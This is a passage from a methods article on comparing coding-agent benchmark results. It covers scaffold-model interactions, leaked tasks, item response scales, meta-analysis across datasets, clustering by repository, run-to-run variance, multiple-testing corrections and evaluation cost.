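Ge and colleagues' formula gives a scaffold the same bonus with every model and on every dataset. They warn that this assumption may fail as companies train models together with their own scaffolds. Exceptions already exist. The full tool set that raised Mistral Medium 3.5's success rate by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified did not measurably help it on Terminal-Bench. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark, and that two pairings, MiniMax with OpenCode and Kimi with Pi, did better at validly completing tasks than the separate effects of the model and scaffold predict. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) also found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model on general assistant tasks (p < 0.0001).

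Such exceptions may be small on average. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes only about 1% of the variation in results to particular combinations of model and scaffold. But if half of all runs succeed, 1% of the variance corresponds to typical shifts of 5 percentage points in success rate, more than the gap between many leading agents.

The high AUC for unseen pairings is weaker evidence than it seems that model and scaffold abilities add together. On SWE-bench Verified, predicting held-out results from the sum of the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. It is therefore hard to tell from these results whether a scaffold adds a fixed bonus or matters only when it is weaker than the model. On SWE-bench Pro and GSO, every model ran in the same scaffold, so those datasets can't be used to test whether the abilities add.

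### Leaked and faulty tasks

If a task's tests reject correct solutions, the statistical model will estimate that the task is very hard. If an agent passes such a task by remembering the original fix, the statistical model will estimate that the agent is unusually able. Krsteski and colleagues did not recheck the tasks they collected, which include all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark is broken. Faulty tasks also limit the score a model can legitimately reach, but Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that scores can rise to 100%.

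Leaks can also distort the link between datasets. Gupta and colleagues measured Qwen scores on SWE-bench Verified and both versions of Pro, which is enough for a rough calculation. The table shows how much harder Pro appears than Verified when only one model links them, assuming all tasks within a dataset are equally difficult.

| Model that links the datasets | Public version of Pro | Later commits removed |
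|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1.11 | 1.18 |

With the leaked fixes removed, the two models' scores give nearly the same estimate of the difference in difficulty. On the public version, Qwen3-Coder Next's scores understate how much harder Pro is by about half, because this model often found the fixes. Using it as the link would underrate every agent that had run only on Pro. A second link is useful because disagreement between the two can be a sign of such an error.

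### How much distances on the scale mean

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Tripling the odds raises a 50% chance to 75% but a 90% chance only to 96%. As long as the statistical model fits the data, a 200-point gap means the same change in odds anywhere on the scale.

Progress looks roughly linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential in METR's task lengths. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that these are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. If so, the order of agents on such a scale is more trustworthy than a claim that one improvement was twice as large as another.

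The estimates can also be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard software was developed for human exams. AI benchmarks typically have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities often cluster.

### Which method suits which comparison

The right method depends on which results exist.

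| Available results | Method | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Different datasets, with many agents on both | Rasch model with shared agents | A likely order of two agents, if the gap is large and the links agree |
| Few shared agents, but shared models and scaffolds | Ge and colleagues' sum of abilities | A good estimate for a new pairing on tasks that others have attempted |
| No results on the new tasks | Difficulty predicted from task content | A rough sorting of tasks from easy to hard |
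| Only total scores on many benchmarks | Epoch AI's indices | A broad comparison of models, but not of scaffolds |

None of these replaces a direct test, but a statistical model can make one much cheaper. In adaptive testing, software updates its estimate of an agent's ability after every task, then picks the task with a predicted chance of success closest to 50%. That task should be the most informative, since a result that was almost certain in advance reveals little.

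Ge and colleagues simulated this for 30 pairings of models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Before an agent had attempted any tasks, adding the model's ability to the scaffold's gave an estimate of the agent's ability that was off by 0.79 on average. Without that starting estimate, it took results from about ten randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

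The developer comparing A and B could therefore run B on 40 tasks from A's dataset, chosen so that B has about a 50% chance of solving each. The standard error of B's estimated ability would then be about 1 / √(40 × 0.25), or 0.32. If A's ability is already well known, that is precise enough to confirm a gap like the 0.94 implied by agent C's results. It is not precise enough to distinguish agents that would score 79% and 80%, because their abilities differ by only 0.06.

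## How can a study test how far its finding generalises?

Suppose a researcher adds a search tool to a scaffold, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent resolves rises by 4 percentage points. Ge and colleagues' formula can't show whether the tool would help elsewhere, because it assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount of ability on every dataset. To find out, the researcher has to run the agent with and without the tool on other tasks. The choice of those tasks mostly determines what the results can show.

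### Stating the claim and choosing datasets

The researcher should write down the claim before seeing the results, including the outcome, the configurations and the range of tasks it covers. "The tool helps coding agents" is too vague to test. A more specific claim would be "The tool raises the resolve rate of strong models on changes to existing repositories, in any common language". Results on Go tasks could show that this claim is false, but it doesn't cover Terminal-Bench.

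The claim also determines which datasets to use, because they should differ in whatever might change the effect. A search tool probably matters most in a large repository when the task description doesn't say where the fault is, so a study of one should also include small repositories and descriptions that name the file. Datasets built by the same rules add less, and they can share tasks. Liu and colleagues report that 93 of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite are also in SWE-bench Verified.

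Next, the researcher runs the same configurations several times on every dataset, under the same limits. The researcher then analyses each dataset separately before pooling them, because pooling can reverse an association found within the individual datasets. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) did much of this to test a change of scaffold with a Qwen3.6 model. The last column of the table counts the repositories in which the change improved results, worsened them or made no difference.

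| Dataset | Gain in resolve rate, in points | 95% interval | Better, worse, same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 17.2 | 9.6 to 20.1 | 6, 0, 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 13.0 | 8.2 to 19.1 | 11, 0, 0 |
| FeatureBench | 0.5 | 0.0 to 1.5 | 1, 0, 21 |

The average gain of about 10 points describes FeatureBench poorly. The two scaffolds tied on 21 of its 22 repositories, probably because the model resolved almost nothing with either. On a score that gives partial credit, changing the scaffold gained 9.1 points, so the change seems to help there too, but too little to get whole tasks resolved.

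### What each design can show

| Design | What a stable result suggests | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks from the same source | The finding doesn't depend on these particular tasks or on memorised fixes | Other sources and kinds of work |
| Disjoint repositories | It doesn't depend on a few projects | Other rules for selecting tasks |
| Other programming languages | It isn't specific to, say, Python | Other types of task |
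| Other types of task | It covers more than, say, issue fixing | Which of the many differences between the tasks matter |
| Leaving out one dataset at a time | No single dataset produces the result | Datasets unlike all those in the study |
| Changing one feature of the same tasks | That feature does or doesn't affect the result | Whether the same holds for other tasks |

Using different repositories for each part of the data matters most when the researcher has tuned something, such as a prompt, on one part. If they split SWE-bench Verified at random, nearly half the tasks in each part will come from Django, and a prompt that suits only Django will look as if it generalises.

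The same configurations also have to attempt the same tasks, as they did in Badertdinov and Golubev's test across languages but not in the one across repositories.

### Changing one feature of the same tasks

Two datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so a change in results between them doesn't show which difference mattered. Rewriting the same tasks avoids this problem. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on three versions of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent received the full description, a vague summary written by GPT-4o, or that summary and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full description. All six models did best with the full description and worst with the summary alone. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the resolve rate it had with the full description.

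Vijayvargiya and colleagues used summaries of complete issues instead of naturally vague issues, which have no complete version to compare with. This made the test less realistic, because real vague issues contain code snippets, error messages and links more often than the summaries do. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so the agent could learn more by asking questions than the summaries had left out.

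*Asking What Matters* (2026) rewrote each issue three times, removing a different random selection of information each time. Researchers can use the resulting 1,500 versions to compare the effects of different kinds of missing information.

A study can also make the same change to tasks from several datasets. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) added hints to tasks from five benchmarks. The hints gave the names, locations and signatures of new functions and classes that the hidden tests rely on. The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, on the four Python benchmarks.

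| Dataset | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 68 | +19.1 | +11.8 | +17.6 |
| FEA-Bench | 44 | +4.5 | 0.0 | +4.5 |
| Doc2Feat-bench | 21 | +9.5 | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| SWE-rebench | 14 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +14.3 |

The hints clearly helped on SWE-bench Pro. On the fifth benchmark, a set of 29 Java tasks, DeepSeek solved 5 without hints and 10 with them. The other results are too uncertain to show whether the hints had an effect. The 14-point gain on SWE-rebench is a difference of two tasks, and each setting was run only once, though results can vary between runs. Without hints, DeepSeek solved 11 of a larger set of 131 Pro tasks on its first run and 14 on its second.

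### A worked example with five datasets

Suppose the researcher tests the search tool on five datasets and measures gains of 4, 3, 1, −2 and 5 points, an average of 2.2. Each gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is roughly how far it would typically be from the true gain because of the particular tasks and runs used.

One way to combine the results is to assume that the tool has the same true effect on all five datasets. The standard error of the average is then

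1.5 / √5 = 0.67

and the 95% interval is 2.2 ± 1.96 × 0.67, or about 0.9 to 3.5. The tool seems to help.

But the gains differ too much for this assumption to be plausible. Their differences from the average are 1.8, 0.8, −1.2, −4.2 and 2.8, and the squares of these differences add up to 30.8. Dividing that by 1.5² gives 13.7. If the true effect were the same everywhere, the result would average about 4 and would be 13.7 or higher less than 1% of the time.

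The alternative, called a random-effects model, allows the true effect to vary between datasets. The two models answer different questions, as Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) explain in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*. The first estimates a single true effect, and the second estimates the average of many. For the second, the uncertainty comes from how much the five gains actually vary:

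variance of the gains = 30.8 / 4 = 7.7

standard error of the average = √(7.7 / 5) = 1.24

With only five values, the variance estimate is uncertain, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, based on the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The interval is 2.2 ± 2.78 × 1.24, or about −1.2 to 5.6. Because it includes zero, the data no longer show that the tool helps on average.

Someone who wants to use the tool on a sixth dataset needs a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the true effect there. The variance of 7.7 includes measurement error of 1.5², or 2.25. The remaining 5.45 is the estimated variance of the true effects, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Adding the uncertainty about the average gives

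√(5.45 + 1.24²) = 2.64

and the interval is 2.2 ± 2.78 × 2.64, or about −5 to 9.5. Some statisticians use 3 degrees of freedom here, which widens it to about −6 to 10.6.

Leaving out one dataset at a time gives average gains between 1.5 and 3.25 points, so the positive average doesn't depend on any single dataset. But if the researcher had tested only the other datasets, they would have predicted a gain of 3.25 points on the fourth, where the tool actually lost 2 points.

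Even these wider intervals are approximate. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a simulation study, notes that the conventional way of calculating the interval for the average can make it too narrow. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution in interpreting prediction intervals, even when, on average, they contain the true effect about as often as they should. Prediction intervals also assume that the sixth dataset resembles the first five as much as those resemble one another, so results from five collections of public Python issues are weak evidence about a company's Java code.

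### Why many tasks don't make up for few datasets

Adding tasks to each dataset reduces the measurement error but not the differences between datasets. The table shows what would happen to both intervals in the example if the true effects varied as much as estimated.

| Plan | Margin for the average | Margin for a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets, as above | ±3.4 points | ±7.3 points |
| 5 datasets, unlimited tasks in each | ±2.9 points | ±7.1 points |
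| 10 datasets, half as many tasks in each | ±2.3 points | ±5.7 points |
| 20 datasets, as many tasks in each as above | ±1.3 points | ±5.1 points |

A study can split the same total number of tasks across ten datasets instead of five, with half as many in each. This is more informative than using five datasets of unlimited size. With only one dataset, the researcher can't estimate how much the effect varies between datasets.

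Even with unlimited datasets, the margin for predicting the effect on a new one would be about 4.6 points, because the effect varies between datasets. To predict more accurately, the researcher would need to know why the tool works on some datasets and not on others.

### Tasks from the same repository

The same reasoning applies within a dataset, because tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

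A simple formula for the loss of information, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies to repeated runs, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of results per group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results.

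*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified to measure how much precision is lost when tasks come from only a few repositories. Twenty tasks from each of two repositories were worth about 26 randomly chosen tasks, which implies a within-repository correlation (ρ) of about 0.03. Five tasks from each of eight repositories were slightly better than 40 random ones. After adjusting for task difficulty, the typical ρ fell to 0.012. Much of the clustering therefore arises because some repositories have harder tasks, which affects all agents, so it should affect a comparison of two agents on the same tasks less than it affects a single agent's score.

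Behaviour can cluster more strongly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found ρ between 0.08 and 0.16 for three measures of agents' behaviour. With ρ at 0.155, the 40 tasks from two repositories would give only about as much information as 10 independent tasks.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examines when developers remove lines of code. Its data covered hundreds of thousands of lines but just over a hundred projects. Clustering by project made the intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only 6 of 15 effects remained significant.

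*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that treating each repository's tasks as a unit, rather than as independent, changed which models were in the leading group on some versions of SWE-bench. Keeping the mix of repositories fixed but still treating tasks as independent made almost no difference.

Researchers can also re-estimate an effect with one repository left out at a time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) compared four versions of a coding agent with a baseline on tasks from 15 repositories. One version's estimated effect stayed negative whichever repository was left out, but the estimates for the other three changed sign. None of the four effects was statistically significant.

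### Variation between repeated runs

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on all of SWE-bench Verified, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each combination was run ten times, and its lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one scaffold.

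Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't reduce the variation. In two such runs on a Django task, the model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between two agents, the number of runs each agent needs is

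n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

If scores have the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a study needs 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level. It needs 36 runs per agent to detect a 1-point difference and 2 to detect a 5-point difference.

These numbers concern a difference on the same 500 tasks and don't show whether it would hold on other tasks. Repeating the same tasks soon stops helping to answer that question. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, making two attempts at every task instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and making six reduces it by 56%. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks.

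Counting repeated runs of the same task as new tasks makes results look far too certain. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), each set-up had 712 runs, but for measuring cost these gave only as much information as about 38 to 45 independent tasks.

### Paired comparisons and multiple tests

Two agents tested on the same tasks should be compared task by task. Both tend to succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones, so this comparison measures the difference between them more precisely, a gain Miller calls "free". Agents ranked next to each other at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard typically get different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √61 / 500, or 1.6 percentage points. Treating their scores of about 75% as independent would give 2.7 points. Researchers should keep the result for every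 task, because they can't do this calculation from total scores alone.

Testing on many datasets also creates more chances for a false positive. If a study tests a useless tool with four models on five datasets, and the 20 tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

Holm's correction limits this risk. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it. *Same Model, Different Harness* applied it to six tests, each counting the repositories in which the change did better or worse. On SWE-bench Verified, the change improved the resolve rate in six repositories and lowered it in none. If the change had no effect, the chance of all six results going in the same direction would be 2 / 2⁶, or 0.031. This was the fifth-smallest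 p-value, so the correction doubled it to 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On SWE-bench Pro, the change did better in all 11 repositories, and the correction raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.006.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits a search for findings to test further. The software library *evalci* (2026) can apply either correction to every comparison between models, not just the ones a researcher chooses to report.

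### Reweighting results to match a team's work

A team whose work differs from a benchmark's mix of tasks can reweight the results. It divides the tasks into groups, takes the agent's resolve rate in each, and averages the rates according to its own mix. Suppose an agent attempts 80 bug fixes and 20 features:

| Type of work | Tasks in benchmark | Resolve rate | Share of team's work |
|---|---|---|---|
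| Bug fixes | 80 | 80% | 30% |
| Features | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Database migrations | 0 | unknown | 20% |

The agent scores 72% on the benchmark. On the team's tasks, bug fixes contribute 0.3 × 80% and features 0.5 × 40%, which adds up to 44%. The remaining fifth of the team's tasks are migrations. The benchmark has none, so reweighting its results can't tell us how often the agent would resolve them. The agent's overall rate on the team's tasks could be anywhere from 44%, if it fails every migration, to 64%, if it resolves them all.

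Even the known part is less certain than the benchmark score, because only 20 tasks represent half of the team's work, and the resolve rate on those tasks has a standard error of 11 points. Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's features are like the team's, but they may differ despite sharing a label.

### A workflow for a team's own code

Shayanfar and colleagues propose that teams check a benchmark against changes they have already made:

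1. Collect past changes of the kind the team wants to delegate. Keep the original request, the code before the change, the accepted patch and the tests, and note what the developers knew at the start. List changes that lack a usable request or tests as gaps, since silently dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real work.
2. Calculate the Spread, Novelty and Centrality indicators for these changes and for candidate benchmarks, on the same scale. Look for local changes that the benchmarks rarely contain, such as edits across several directories, and add public or local tasks to cover them.
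3. Run the complete configuration. For every attempt, record the model, scaffold, instructions, tools, limits, patch and outcome. Keep runs that failed to start or finish separate from those that failed the tests, and report how many tasks the agent attempted and resolved in each group.
4. Read the unusually large and small patches, including those that passed. If they suggest an improvement, such as clearer descriptions of interfaces, compare it with the current set-up on the same tasks before adopting it.

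Shayanfar and colleagues haven't yet tried the workflow in a company or measured how much effort it takes.

According to Liu and colleagues, a team with 100 tasks can reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points between two agents if it treats their results as independent. A paired comparison can detect smaller differences. Liu and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance whether a timed-out run counts as a failure. They suggest replacing the tasks periodically, because an internal benchmark becomes too easy for the same reasons a public one does.

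### What a paper should report

To judge how far a finding reaches, readers need to know:

- the claim and the range of tasks it covers, and whether the researchers settled these before seeing the results
- the exact model, scaffold, settings and limits, and how unfinished runs were scored
- the results for each dataset, including those where the change had no effect or did harm
- the number of tasks, repositories and runs, and how evenly the tasks are spread over the repositories
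- the paired difference for each comparison, with an interval that allows for clustering
- how many comparisons the researchers made, and how they corrected for them
- how much the effect varied between datasets, with a prediction interval if there are enough of them
- which tasks were excluded, and how they differ from the rest

Kim and colleagues measured how evenly the tasks were spread over repositories by using the effective number of repositories, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each repository's share of the tasks. If one repository supplies half the tasks and ten others supply 5% each, the effective number is 1 / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²), or about 3.6, although there are 11 repositories. They also compared the 381 tasks they selected with the 848 they left out, to check that they hadn't favoured easy tasks or a few projects.

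A claim based on one dataset should name the dataset and use the past tense. For the search tool, the researcher could write: "With this model and scaffold, the tool raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4 points (95% interval 1 to 7). We did not test it on other datasets." "The tool improves coding agents" would be a much broader claim. After the test on five datasets, the researcher could accurately say that the average gain was 2.2 points, with results ranging from −2 to 5, and that the tool's average effect on such datasets remains uncertain.

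### The cost of testing broadly

Jordan and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous benchmarking can require too many resources to be practical, and that researchers should instead run controlled experiments on how algorithms work. Shibaev and colleagues reply that such experiments are valuable but can't replace measurements of where a method is useful.

Testing agents on several benchmarks is expensive. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. A single evaluation on the 300 web tasks of *WebArena-Pro* (2026) cost $166 for Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, $386 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5, and $689 for OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime. At $386 per evaluation, testing an agent with and without a tool on five datasets would cost about $3,900 if each evaluation were run once, and about $19,300 if each were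 run five times. Published costs are an unreliable basis for a budget, though. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that they differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

A study can save money by leaving out tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents, even with new scaffolds, but predictions of their scores became unreliable. The method is therefore better for testing whether a ranking holds than for measuring how many points a tool adds, because the gain will usually look larger on these tasks than on the full dataset. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* also warns that medium-difficulty tasks can make an agent look cheaper to run than it is.

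A study can spread the same number of tasks over more repositories and datasets for little extra money, though setting them up takes work. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* covered five benchmarks for about $2,300 by using small subsets and single runs, which was enough to show that hints had a large effect on SWE-bench Pro. Some questions, such as Liu and colleagues' about the SWE-bench leaderboards, can be answered from published results for individual tasks, without new runs.

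A researcher who can test on only one more dataset should choose the one on which the claim seems most likely to fail. For the search tool, that might be tasks in small repositories whose descriptions already name the faulty file. If the tool still helps there, the claim becomes much more credible, and if it doesn't, the researcher has found a limit to state in the paper.
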